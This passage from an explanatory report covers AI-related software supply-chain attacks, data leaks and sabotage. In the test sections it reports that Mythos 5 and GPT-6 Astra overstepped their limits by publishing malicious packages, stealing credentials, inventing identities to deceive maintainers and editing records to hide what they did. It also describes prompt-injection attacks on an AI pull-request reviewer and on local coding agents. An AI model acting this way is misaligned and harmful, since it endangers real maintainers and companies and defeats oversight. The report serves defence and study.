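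A model that invents packages less often can still be far more useful to an attacker if it repeats the same name. Suppose two models each answer 100,000 requests. The first invents a package in 20% of its answers but never repeats a name, so an attacker who registers one of those 20,000 names reaches at most one request. The second invents a package in only 4% of its answers, but a quarter of those 4,000 answers use the same name. An attacker who registers that name reaches 1,000 requests, and if half of them lead to an installation, the package is installed 500 times.

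Models repeat invented package names often enough for attackers to exploit them. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can find the repeated names by asking common questions several times. Users word their questions differently, though, so a name that always returns for one exact prompt may come up less often in practice.

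Churilov's results show that some invented names recur across prompts and models. All five models invented the same 104 names, which made up under 5% of the 2,282 different invented names but 42% of the 6,363 times a model named a nonexistent package. Each came up 26 times on average, compared with fewer than two for the others. The experiment cost about $1,160, a rough indication of what an attacker would have to spend to find such names.

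The registries block some of these registrations. Four of the 16 shared npm names begin with a prefix reserved for another organisation. PyPI told Churilov that its rules would let outsiders register 41 names from an earlier version of his list. According to the original paper, that version had 127 shared names, but some were correct names for loading real packages.

### Invented names that someone registered

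In March 2024 the researcher Bar Lanyado reported that he had uploaded an empty package to PyPI as huggingface-cli, a name that models kept inventing. Root.cz reports that it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months, and that Alibaba copied the incorrect install command into the documentation of one of its projects. Some of the downloads may have been automated.

Other invented names spread through skills, so an agent that follows a skill can use a nonexistent package name without inventing it. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes react-codeshift, a blend of two real package names, jscodeshift and react-codemod. According to Aikido, the name first appeared when someone added 47 model-written skills to a project in a single change. People copied and translated the skills without checking the name, and by January 2026 it was in 237 GitHub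 repositories. Eriksen registered an empty package under that name before an attacker could, and it soon had downloads.

Attackers seem to register invented names only occasionally. Churilov found that 25 of his 2,282 names had been registered within about six months. At least one of the new packages contained malware, but researchers may have registered some of the others to reserve the names. His list of shared names had been public by accident for most of that time, yet its names were no more likely to be registered than the others, though the numbers were too small to rule out a modest effect. The models also suggested the names of at least 23 packages that the registries had previously removed as malware.

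Koi, which described the npm campaign PhantomRaven in October 2025, linked the campaign's package names to slopsquatting. However, the fact that a model might invent a package's name does not prove that a model led anyone to install it.

The same weakness affects other components. *Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo et al., 2026) reports that agents asked to recommend a skill frequently invent one. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes HalluSquatting, in which an attacker registers an invented resource and fills it with prompt injections. An agent that fetches the resource can then run the attacker's commands. Tom's Hardware reports that the highest rate at which agents invented code repositories in the tests was 85%.

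### PromptMink and packages that appeal to assistants

An attacker can publish a useful package instead of waiting for a model to make up a package name. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign that Pezo's company, ReversingLabs, calls PromptMink. The company tracked more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months.

The packages formed two layers. First-layer packages offered functions for cryptocurrency developers and contained no malicious code. They depended on many popular packages and on a few from the second layer, which stole secrets. Installing a first-layer package therefore also installed the malware.

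This structure also helped the campaign survive. On 7 October 2025, npm removed a second-layer package, @hash-validator/v2. The attackers published the same code as @validate-sdk/v2 that day, then updated the first-layer package, @solana-launchpad/sdk, to use it. They lost only a package that was easy to replace, while the one developers knew kept its name and history.

In February 2026, a commit (a recorded change to a project's code) that listed Claude Opus as a co-author brought the malware into openpaw-graveyard, an autonomous cryptocurrency trading agent. Pezo's introduction and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* say the project added the malicious package, @validate-sdk/v2. Pezo's more detailed account says it added @solana-launchpad/sdk, which would have brought in @validate-sdk/v2 automatically. If so, whoever chose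 @solana-launchpad/sdk may never have seen the malicious package's name.

ReversingLabs observed the packages, their malicious code and the co-authored commit, but it partly inferred the assistant's role. The co-author line indicates that Claude helped with the change, but it doesn't show whether Claude found the package or the developer asked for it by name. The title of Pezo's article is therefore more definite than the commit alone justifies. The record of the coding session could show how the package was chosen.

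Pezo also suggests that the attackers' real targets "might have been" coding agents looking for a perfect match, because the packages' documentation praised how well they worked. The other case he found fits this idea. In January 2026 a bot called Zora wrote on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, that @solana-launchpad/sdk had a function it needed to create a cryptocurrency. But enthusiastic documentation appeals to people too, and two cases are too few to support Pezo's claim that the packages fooled agents more successfully than humans.

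Pezo's strongest point is that attackers can test this kind of lure in advance by giving a coding assistant typical tasks, seeing which package it chooses and rewriting the documentation until it chooses theirs. The attackers in this case left text from a language model in their files, including a question about whether to disguise the documentation as well. This indicates that they used AI to write the packages, but not that they tested them on assistants this way.

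## How AI is used to carry out supply-chain attacks

Attackers rarely leave proof that they used AI. The PromptMink group did, because some of its files still contained text from a language model. In other cases, investigators usually have to rely on what an attacker claims or how polished the code looks. The quality of the evidence also depends on whether the attacker is suspected of using AI to find a weak project, write a convincing package, search a victim's machine or spread the attack to the next victim.

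### Finding weak projects

Many open-source projects automatically start a build job when someone submits a pull request (a proposed change to the code). On GitHub, some of these jobs run with the project's permissions and secrets. If such a job also runs code from the pull request, or copies text from it into a command, a stranger can take control of the job.

In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw searched for projects with this mistake. It described itself as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5" and asked for cryptocurrency donations. Varun Sharma's analysis for the security company StepSecurity, *hackerbot-claw* (2026), found that the account's profile listed 9 classes of weakness with 47 subtypes. SC Media reports that the account claimed to have scanned about 47,000 repositories. It attacked at least seven, including projects from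 Microsoft and Datadog.

The bot tried to run much the same malicious program in each attack but varied how it launched it. It made six attempts in 18 hours on awesome-go, a popular list of Go software. The first four failed for technical reasons. The last two worked, and the final one sent the attacker a token that allowed changes to the project.

Trivy, the security scanner, suffered the most damage. On 28 February, one of its build jobs ran the bot's code, which stole an access token. The attacker used the token 19 minutes later to change the project directly. Sharma, summarising a disclosure by Trivy's owner, Aqua Security, reports that the attacker also replaced the repository with an empty one, deleted years of releases and published a suspicious version of Trivy's editor extension. Less than three weeks later, another attack on Trivy probably made the attack on LiteLLM possible.

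Sharma's count of compromised projects varies from four to six. Eilon Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, confirms three: Trivy, awesome-go and Akri. Sharma's evidence is also strongest for those three. For the Microsoft and Datadog projects, he infers success mainly from unexplained pauses of about two and a half minutes in the build logs. At a seventh project, RustPython, the attacker's command started but failed before it could download anything.

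It is less clear how much of this an AI did. The only source for the name of the account's model is the account, and Pillar Security lists the model as "claimed". Pillar Security also found that the account's profile regularly fetched content from a private file, which would have let a person send the bot new instructions. Cohen calls the account "autonomous or semi-autonomous", which fits this evidence better than Sharma's statement that it "wasn't a human attacker working weekends".

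The bot also didn't need AI to find its targets. Sharma notes that an automatic check of a project's build settings can catch these mistakes, and an attacker can run the same check. A language model would have been more useful afterwards, for adapting the attack to each project and fixing it when it failed.

Newer models can carry out much harder intrusions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted attack path. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network in every completed run, at median costs of $429 and $168 respectively. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The test did not involve a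 supply chain, but a model that can do this could presumably also find an insecurely configured build job.

#### The attempt on an AI reviewer

One of hackerbot-claw's targets, ambient-code, used Claude to review pull requests. The attacker submitted a pull request that replaced the project's instruction file. The new file contained instructions for Claude to alter the project's front page, commit the change and post a false approval. In a second pull request, the attacker disguised similar instructions as the project's review policy. The build job loaded the attacker's file as if the maintainers had written it.

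Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised both attempts, refused to follow the instructions and warned the maintainers not to accept the changes. If the account told the truth about its model, the attacker was also using Claude.

Sharma concludes that Claude's detection was the only defence in the campaign that worked. But the project had also restricted Claude to a few commands for reading and commenting on pull requests, which would have blocked the first two actions even if Claude had obeyed. The restriction would not have blocked the false approval, which needed only a comment, so Claude's refusal mattered most there. Two refusals by one model are too few to show how reliably it would refuse a better-disguised request.

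### Writing convincing packages

Careless writing used to give many malicious packages away. *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* (AWS, July 2026, updated August 2026) argues that generative AI has removed this clue. Attackers can now produce thousands of lines of well-commented code, with good documentation, a plausible history of changes and invented maintainers. They can also make every copy different, so scanners have no fixed pattern to look for.

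AWS gives no figures for any of this and does not connect it to the attacks in the title. Those attacks affected four npm packages: typo-crypto in March 2025, debug and chalk in September 2025, and axios in March 2026. Axios has more than 100 million downloads a week. AWS attributes all four attacks to one North Korean group with "medium confidence", based on similar methods, reused code and signs from the servers that controlled the malware.

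The group got into debug, chalk and axios by deceiving a maintainer of each package, then published updates containing malicious code. AWS cites an estimate by the security company Wiz that the malicious versions of debug and chalk affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours. The group may have used AI to write its messages or code, but AWS reports no evidence of this. The typo-crypto attack, which AWS thinks was a rehearsal, had few downloads.

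AWS also describes attackers who split malware across several harmless-looking packages, fetch the harmful part later from a server, or encrypt it so analysts cannot read it in advance. Some malware checks whether it is on a real developer's machine before it acts. A model could speed up this work, but skilled programmers can do all of it without one.

AWS also expects attackers to put more hidden instructions in packages to persuade AI-based scanners that malicious code is safe. Five months before AWS's warning, hackerbot-claw tried something similar on ambient-code's AI reviewer.

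A sudden increase in malicious packages is not good evidence that attackers are using AI. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* describes people who automatically generated and published packages on npm to collect cryptocurrency rewards. An ordinary script can do this, but a measure of AI use based on the number of new malicious packages would include all of them.

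### Searching a victim's machine

Malware normally looks for secrets in places its author listed in advance. An AI assistant can also open unfamiliar files and judge whether they look valuable. If the victim already has an assistant installed, the attacker doesn't have to supply a model or pay for it, and the assistant may already have permission to read the files.

The attackers behind the malicious Nx packages of late August 2025 tried to exploit this. Nx is a set of tools for building software, mostly in JavaScript, and the malicious packages called on AI tools that victims already had. AWS describes this as an attempt to scale the attack through generative AI, but judging whether it worked would require knowing how many assistants complied and whether they found anything that an ordinary search would have missed.

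The malicious Trivy extension used the same idea. Cohen counts two malicious releases and treats them as part of the hackerbot-claw campaign. The releases contained prompt injections for AI agents on the developer's computer. According to a blog post by Robert, version 1.8.13 was meant to make the agent write a report of what it found and upload it to a GitHub repository with a particular name. The extension was available for about 34 hours.

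Robert found no public repository with that name. This suggests that the theft seldom or never worked as intended, but does not rule it out. An agent could have created a private repository, or someone could have deleted a public one. Version 1.8.13 had also refined an earlier method of sending the data out. It is unclear whether any agents refused. Perhaps hardly anyone installed the extension on a machine with a suitable agent.

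Attackers who search this way need the AI assistant to comply, but they can also include ordinary malicious code, as TrapDoor did, so they lose little if the assistant refuses.

### Spreading further

There is hardly any evidence that criminals have used AI for this last task. Shai-Hulud repeated the same steps with every publishing credential it stole, and using a model would only have made those steps slower and less predictable.

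A model could help more when the next step is hard to plan, such as when a stolen password opens an unfamiliar system or a maintainer has to be persuaded to accept a change. AI agents have attempted both during safety tests, without being asked to attack the people and companies involved.

### Supply-chain attacks by models under test

Before a model is released or made more widely available, developers and government institutes test whether it can carry out cyberattacks. They usually disable the classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous requests, to measure what the model itself can do. In two cases in July 2026, agents in such tests turned out to have acted on the real internet. A third test, in September, took place entirely in a simulation.

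#### Anthropic's disclosure of a real PyPI package

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises. Anthropic had left off its usual safeguards against misuse, but the models still had their safety training.

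In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions for a fictional company's staff to install a PyPI package that did not exist. It worked out that it could register the name and wait for the company to install its code. Attackers do the same with package names that documentation mentions by mistake. Mythos 5 needed an email address to open a PyPI account, so it tried to get a phone number, and then money to pay for one, before it found a free email provider that PyPI accepted.

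The malicious package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's automatic defences removed it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. Mythos 5 obtained the company's credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's systems. It had no information about the company when it published the package.

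Anthropic first attributed the incident to Claude's belief that it was in a simulation. Mythos 5 had written early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew this explanation as too strong. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the exercise and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model more often admitted that it might cause harm, but its behaviour changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the attack to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

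Anthropic also recreated the situation in a simulation, using a task that could be solved only by exceeding the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Because the exercise rewards breaking the rules, these rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary coding. Anthropic's wider search of its records found four incidents in total, and only this one involved a malicious package.

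#### AISI's 122 runs on the open internet

AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and disabled the developers' classifiers. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

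In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the change in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Mythos 5 also sent files and messages to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run its code, and it planted instructions for other AI systems to find.

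This resembles the campaigns AWS describes, in which attackers pose as helpful contributors for weeks or months before attacking. Mythos 5 tried to do the same within a few days, which may be one reason it failed. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on a person being alert.

The two Sol actions came from one run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5 out of its 43, or about 21%. That is a poor estimate of how often the model would attack if it started fresh each time, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files.

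AISI's own setup contributed to the attacks. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, though in others it had everything it needed and still broke the rules. OpenAI points out that the prompt named several systems as out of scope but did not explain how agents could use the internet. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, leaves open how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was dealing with real people.

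#### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

AISI then built a simulated internet to study this behaviour without endangering anyone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. AISI tested Astra before its release, with its classifiers turned off.

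The title of that article combines two results. The 29.2% appears to come from the original instructions. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra "still occasionally" completed an attack.

Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The test therefore does not show what Astra would have done if someone had said no.

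AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results, since Astra may have behaved differently once it noticed signs that the internet was fake. A model might attack more freely if it thinks no one can get hurt, or behave better if it suspects a test.

Other tests rank the models differently. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in OpenAI's own figures, Sol went beyond its permitted scope 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI has since added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. AISI's simulation is one such setting.

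| | Anthropic's PyPI incident | AISI's 122 runs | AISI's September test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 in most cases; GPT-5.6 Sol in one run | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 |
| Internet | Real, by mistake | Real, on purpose | Simulated |
| What the model knew | The prompt said there was no internet access | The prompt named some systems as out of scope but gave no rules for using the internet | A later version of the instructions limited the scope to listed local systems |
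| Classifiers | Off | Off | Off |
| Outcome | Code ran on 15 real systems; a security company lost credentials | A maintainer refused the malicious code; no known harm | Completed attacks in 29.2%, 6.3% and 0% of runs |

### Whether AI explains the rise in attacks

AWS says that supply-chain attacks have become more numerous and sophisticated since 2024, largely because of North Korean and criminal groups. Even without AI, these groups have reasons to attack more often, because compromising one popular package can give them access to thousands of companies. AI may have reduced the effort each attack takes, but AWS has not measured by how much.

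The attacks with the largest known reach mostly relied on older methods. The North Korean group deceived maintainers, and Shai-Hulud used stolen publishing credentials. Even hackerbot-claw, the best-documented attack that may have been run by an AI, exploited well-known mistakes in build settings. All of these weaknesses would exist even if attackers had no access to AI.

Known cases could understate how much attackers use AI. A careful attacker deletes any telltale text the model leaves in the code, and good code looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Some claims of AI use are probably exaggerated. An account that asks for donations, as hackerbot-claw did, has a reason to present itself as an impressive AI. Security companies that sell protection against automated attacks also have an incentive to accept such claims.

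The tests are better evidence of what AI could do next. In Anthropic's incident, a model came up with an idea, published a package, stole credentials and carried out a second intrusion without a person directing any step. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked this. But attackers can avoid a provider's safeguards by running an open model on their own machines. AISI found that recent open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks.

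## How sensitive data is leaked

Most of the attacks described so far targeted secrets or other private data, whether a person or a model carried them out. A compromised component can leak such data only if it can reach the data, something triggers the collection, and the data has a route out.

### The three conditions on one workstation

A developer's workstation might hold a product's source code, the company's cloud keys and a copy of its customer database. Suppose the developer's coding assistant depends on a package with a malicious hook that runs whenever Python starts. The hook runs under the developer's account, so it can read all three and send copies to the attacker over the normal internet connection. The table shows what happens if the developer changes one thing.

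| Change | Condition affected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The database moves to a server, and the workstation keeps no login for it | Reach | Source code and cloud keys still leak |
| Python never starts where the package is installed | Trigger | Nothing leaks until it does |
| The workstation can connect only to the company's code-hosting service | Route out | Nothing reaches the attacker's server directly, but data may leave through the code host |
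| The workstation has no outgoing connections | Route out | Nothing leaves, but the assistant cannot use a hosted model either |

Moving the database may not protect it for long. If the stolen cloud keys also give access to the new server or its backups, the attacker can use them from another computer, where the workstation's restrictions do not apply. A component can therefore reach everything that the secrets on the machine unlock.

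Malware can also leak data through code-hosting services. According to the security company CloudSEK, when the malware in the malicious LiteLLM releases could not send stolen data to the attackers' server, it created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded the data there. Kurmi (2026), in *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations*, argues that allowing build jobs to connect only to approved addresses would have stopped the theft in every attack of that campaign. This seems too strong, because many build jobs need access to GitHub, so it would have to be an approved address. Kurmi's company, StepSecurity, sells this kind of control.

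### What AI tools add

A coding assistant needs to read a whole project to work on it, so it doesn't look suspicious when it opens an unfamiliar file. Its saved conversations may also hold unreleased code and customer records that the developer pasted in to explain a problem. An attacker who copies the conversations gets this material even if the original files are stored elsewhere.

Gateways such as LiteLLM often hold cloud credentials as well as keys for model providers. Trend Micro notes that this makes them valuable even to attackers who are not specifically targeting AI companies. An assistant with connectors to a company's email and customer records can reach both from a laptop that stores almost nothing.

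Leaks through code-completion extensions can be hard to detect because these extensions normally send source code to the model's server as the developer types, over a connection the developer has approved. If a malicious extension also sent the code to a second address, a network log would show it. But if the extension's publisher runs the approved server and secretly keeps the code, the traffic leaving the developer's machine looks the same as it would if the code were not kept. The developer then has to rely on the publisher's promises about what it stores.

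### Theft by code and disclosure by an agent

On the hypothetical workstation, the malicious hook reads the files and sends them out itself, as the postmark-mcp connector did with emails. It can do this when the assistant's model is not running.

An agent can also leak data without any malicious program. Suppose it reads a skill that tells it to attach the computer's settings to every bug report. The agent uses its normal tools to open the settings file, which contains cloud keys, and posts the keys through a connector the user has approved. The leak happens because the agent follows the instruction, and any tool that sends text to an outsider can carry the data. The agent may also summarise or translate what it sends, so a filter that searches for exact copies of customer records could miss them.

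The tests of skills without code showed that disclosure by an agent is less predictable than theft by code. The two also leave different evidence. When an agent discloses data, its saved conversation should show which file it read and where it sent the contents. Malicious code bypasses the model, so a normal-looking conversation does not rule out theft.

### Salesloft Drift

An attacker can also steal an AI tool's permissions and use them from elsewhere. Drift, an AI chat agent from Salesloft, connects to its customers' accounts at other services through OAuth tokens, which let one program act in another service on a user's behalf. A stolen token can give an attacker lasting access without a password or a second login step, as Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) explains.

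*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of how an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export data from companies' accounts at Salesforce, a service for storing customer records. From about 8 to 18 August 2025, the attacker exported large amounts of data, including support cases, user details and sales opportunities. The attacker then searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues think these secrets were the main aim. Support cases can contain them because customers sometimes paste a key into a request for help.

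The three conditions were met without a malicious program on any customer's computer. The tokens gave access to the records, the attacker's queries triggered the collection, and Salesforce's normal export functions provided the route out. Nothing in Google's account suggests that the attacker had to manipulate Drift's model.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft initially indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. Google corrected this on 28 August, after finding that the attacker had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The attacker could read only mailboxes connected to Drift. Google advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

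Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The attacker deleted the records of the export jobs but not Salesforce's logs, so each organisation could still check what had happened to its data.

### Context.ai and Vercel

Context.ai, which makes an AI tool of the same name, also lost some of its users' OAuth tokens. Trend Micro traces the intrusion to password-stealing malware at the company in about February 2026. In March, Context.ai noticed an intruder in its Amazon cloud account and blocked the access. According to its bulletin, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), the company learned only later that the intruder had probably taken tokens belonging to some of its consumer users.

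One Vercel employee used the tool. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker used the access gained from Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, then the employee's Vercel account, and from there entered Vercel's internal systems. Vercel hosts websites and applications, and its customers store environment variables there, often including keys and database passwords. Customers can mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody can read its value later. The attacker listed and decrypted variables without this mark.

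Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, so a review of Vercel's supplier contracts might not have revealed the connection. The affected Vercel customers were one step further away and may never have heard of the tool.

Vercel says a limited subset of its customers was affected but doesn't give a number. Someone using the name of the hacking group ShinyHunters advertised the stolen data for $2 million, but the advertisement doesn't prove what data the seller had. Vercel worked with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket to check the npm packages it publishes, and they found no tampering.

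When Vercel searched its logs more widely, it also found a few customer accounts with signs of compromise that seemed unrelated to this incident. An account misused after a well-known breach may therefore have been compromised in some other way, which makes it harder to count the victims of any one attack.

### Mercor's losses after LiteLLM

Mercor recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data. Mercor said in a statement that it was one of thousands of firms affected by the LiteLLM compromise (The Record, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*).

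The extortion group Lapsus$ said it had Mercor's data, and it published a sample. BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* reports that the group auctioned what it said was 4 terabytes of data, including 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and 3 terabytes of files such as video interviews and identity documents.

SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack* says it is unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, since a different group, TeamPCP, carried out the attack on LiteLLM. The LiteLLM malware mainly collected secrets. If the malware led to the theft of Mercor's files, someone probably used those secrets afterwards to access Mercor's storage, but this is an inference.

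The breach may also have exposed some Mercor customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects, according to reports that Fortune calls unconfirmed. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) says that Meta halted its work with Mercor.

### What the figure of 434,000 pipelines counts

In August 2026, CloudSEK estimated that the wider campaign had potentially exposed more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 build pipelines. It worked from records obtained through its intelligence sources and did not examine the companies' machines. The records covered compromised versions of LiteLLM and two security scanners, Trivy and Checkmarx's KICS.

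InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* reports that the security company Hudson Rock obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of data from the campaign and found 433,909 files in it. CloudSEK's figure of 434,000 pipelines therefore appears to be a rounded count of files. One pipeline can produce many files because the malware can capture its settings and secrets each time the pipeline runs. CloudSEK's list includes 5,642 runs for the telecoms company Orange alone.

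Other companies seem to have examined the same material but counted different things. The security company SOCRadar (2026) analysed records for individual organisations, while Kurmi counted distinct secrets.

| Analysis | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| CloudSEK | About 434,000 | "Pipelines", apparently files |
| InfoStealers | 433,909 | Files in the archive |
| InfoStealers | 118,829 | Captured build environments linked to a company |
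| InfoStealers | 2,488 | Company domains linked to those environments |
| SOCRadar | 2,188 | Organisations with individual records |
| Kurmi | 2,186 | Organisations |
| Kurmi | 78,330 | Distinct secrets |

Hudson Rock linked only about 27% of the files to a company, with an average of 48 files per domain. Many of the others contain keys or passwords but nothing that identifies the owner, who may not know about the leak. Some of the matches to companies needed careful checking. In one case, the email address in a file belonged to SiriusXM, but the server names showed that the data came from a subsidiary, AdsWizz.

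#### How much came from LiteLLM

InfoStealers attributes the whole archive to the malicious LiteLLM package, but SOCRadar's timestamps contradict this. The earliest is 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 18 minutes after the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy and more than four days before they published the first malicious version of LiteLLM. Of the 2,188 organisations, 2,085 (95%) appear in the data before 24 March, the day of the LiteLLM attack.

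If the timestamps are right, the malicious LiteLLM version was the first source of loss for at most 103 of these organisations. Some of the other 2,085 may have installed it later and lost more data. Corgea (2026) therefore recommends treating the confirmed LiteLLM attack and the larger set of leaked secrets separately, and checking each organisation individually.

#### Exposure or confirmed theft

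CloudSEK calls its figures "reconstructed exposure" and warns that they do not prove that attackers compromised every listed company or stole every credential. Kurmi makes the stronger claim that the attackers stole 78,330 secrets from 2,186 organisations.

If the archive is genuine, each file in it contains data that left a machine, which is stronger evidence of theft than a record that a company installed a malicious version. However, the file may belong to a different company, and it may not contain a usable secret. SOCRadar rates 56% of its matches as high confidence, 39% as medium and 6% as low. CloudSEK's list, for example, has 2,242 runs for Volkswagen but no secrets. A high number of secrets can also be misleading, since SOCRadar found one organisation with 3,459 secrets in only six files.

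You also can't tell from a file whether anyone later used a secret from it, but in a few cases someone probably did. SOCRadar reports that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that an attacker entered a European Commission cloud account through the Trivy stage of the campaign and took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data. The security company Sophos has confirmed at least one ransomware attack that used credentials from TeamPCP.

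### The resale of stolen AI access

SOCRadar and Kurmi both found OpenAI keys from 157 organisations, about 7% of the total. SOCRadar also counted organisations that had leaked other secrets, including Amazon cloud keys (321) and tokens for logging in to internal services (1,001). But a thief can easily make money from an AI key, even with no interest in the victim's data.

Business Standard reports that Unit 42 calls this "token jacking". "Token" here means an access token or key. A reseller runs an intermediary service, known as a "transfer station", that uses a stolen key to pass customers' requests to the AI provider. The customers pay less than the provider's normal price, and the provider bills the key's owner for all the usage. Unit 42 found companies that had run up millions of dollars in charges before they discovered and stopped the misuse. Business Standard does not say how many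 companies were affected.

Raj Shastrakar, who heads Unit 42 in India and the surrounding region, says companies encourage experiments with AI by giving developers high spending limits and broad permissions. Some developer accounts can create new keys. If a thief uses such an account to make more keys, cancelling the original key may not stop the misuse.

The damage depends on what the stolen credential allows. If a key can only send requests to a model, its owner may lose only money. Stolen gateway credentials can be worse because they may expose the company's prompts and other data, according to CloudSEK.

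### Why removing the package does not end the harm

Removing a malicious package may leave other malware on the machine. The LiteLLM malware installed a separate backdoor that regularly checked for new instructions. On Kubernetes, a system for running software across a group of machines, the malware also tried to spread to every machine in the group. SOCRadar's last record of collected data dates from 20:09 UTC on 24 March, several hours after PyPI had blocked the malicious versions. SOCRadar attributes the late collection to machines that were already infected.

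A stolen secret still works after the infected machine is fully cleaned, until its owner revokes it. Many owners never do. *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a report from the security company GitGuardian, found that of the secrets leaked in public code and confirmed to work in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026. The share could be lower for TeamPCP's victims, because victims of a widely reported attack may react faster than developers who never noticed their mistake.

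Replacing secrets one at a time can also fail. After hackerbot-claw's attack on Trivy, Aqua Security replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once. It later said the attacker might have seen the new ones. TeamPCP used the remaining access to attack Trivy on 19 March.

Stolen secrets can also pass to other criminals. CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations* reports that CloudSEK found no sign of the campaign's secrets on underground markets. However, SOCRadar saw someone offering more than 150 gigabytes of the campaign's data on Telegram. That is close to the size of Hudson Rock's archive, which suggests that the offer was real, although a fraudster could have copied the figure from public reports. HSToday's *FBI Warns of TeamPCP Supply Chain Attacks Impacting Widely Used Software Tools*, which covers a July FBI alert, adds that TeamPCP has worked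 with other groups and threatened to publish victims' data.

Vercel similarly advises customers to replace the keys stored in a project or account before deleting it, because deletion does not cancel them. Stolen source code, customer records and identity documents are harder to deal with than keys, because their owners cannot make the stolen copies useless.

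## How a compromised tool is turned to sabotage

Many stolen secrets let an attacker do more than read data. A token that gives access to copy a company's source code often gives access to change or delete it too. An attacker with this access can destroy data or systems, insert faults into code, or alter the records and decisions that people rely on.

### What each form of sabotage requires

To destroy anything, an attacker needs permission to delete or overwrite it. A compromised tool usually has that permission for the developer's own files, and stolen cloud keys can extend it to the company's servers. The owner usually finds out quickly because something stops working. Recovery then depends on whether a copy exists that the attacker couldn't reach.

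To insert a fault, an attacker must be able to change the source code or influence what the assistant writes. Suppose a compromised assistant repairs a login page and leaves out the limit on password attempts. The page works and passes its tests, so the fault may stay hidden until someone exploits it. Correcting one line is easy, but the developer also has to find the fault, review everything else the assistant wrote and get a new version to every customer.

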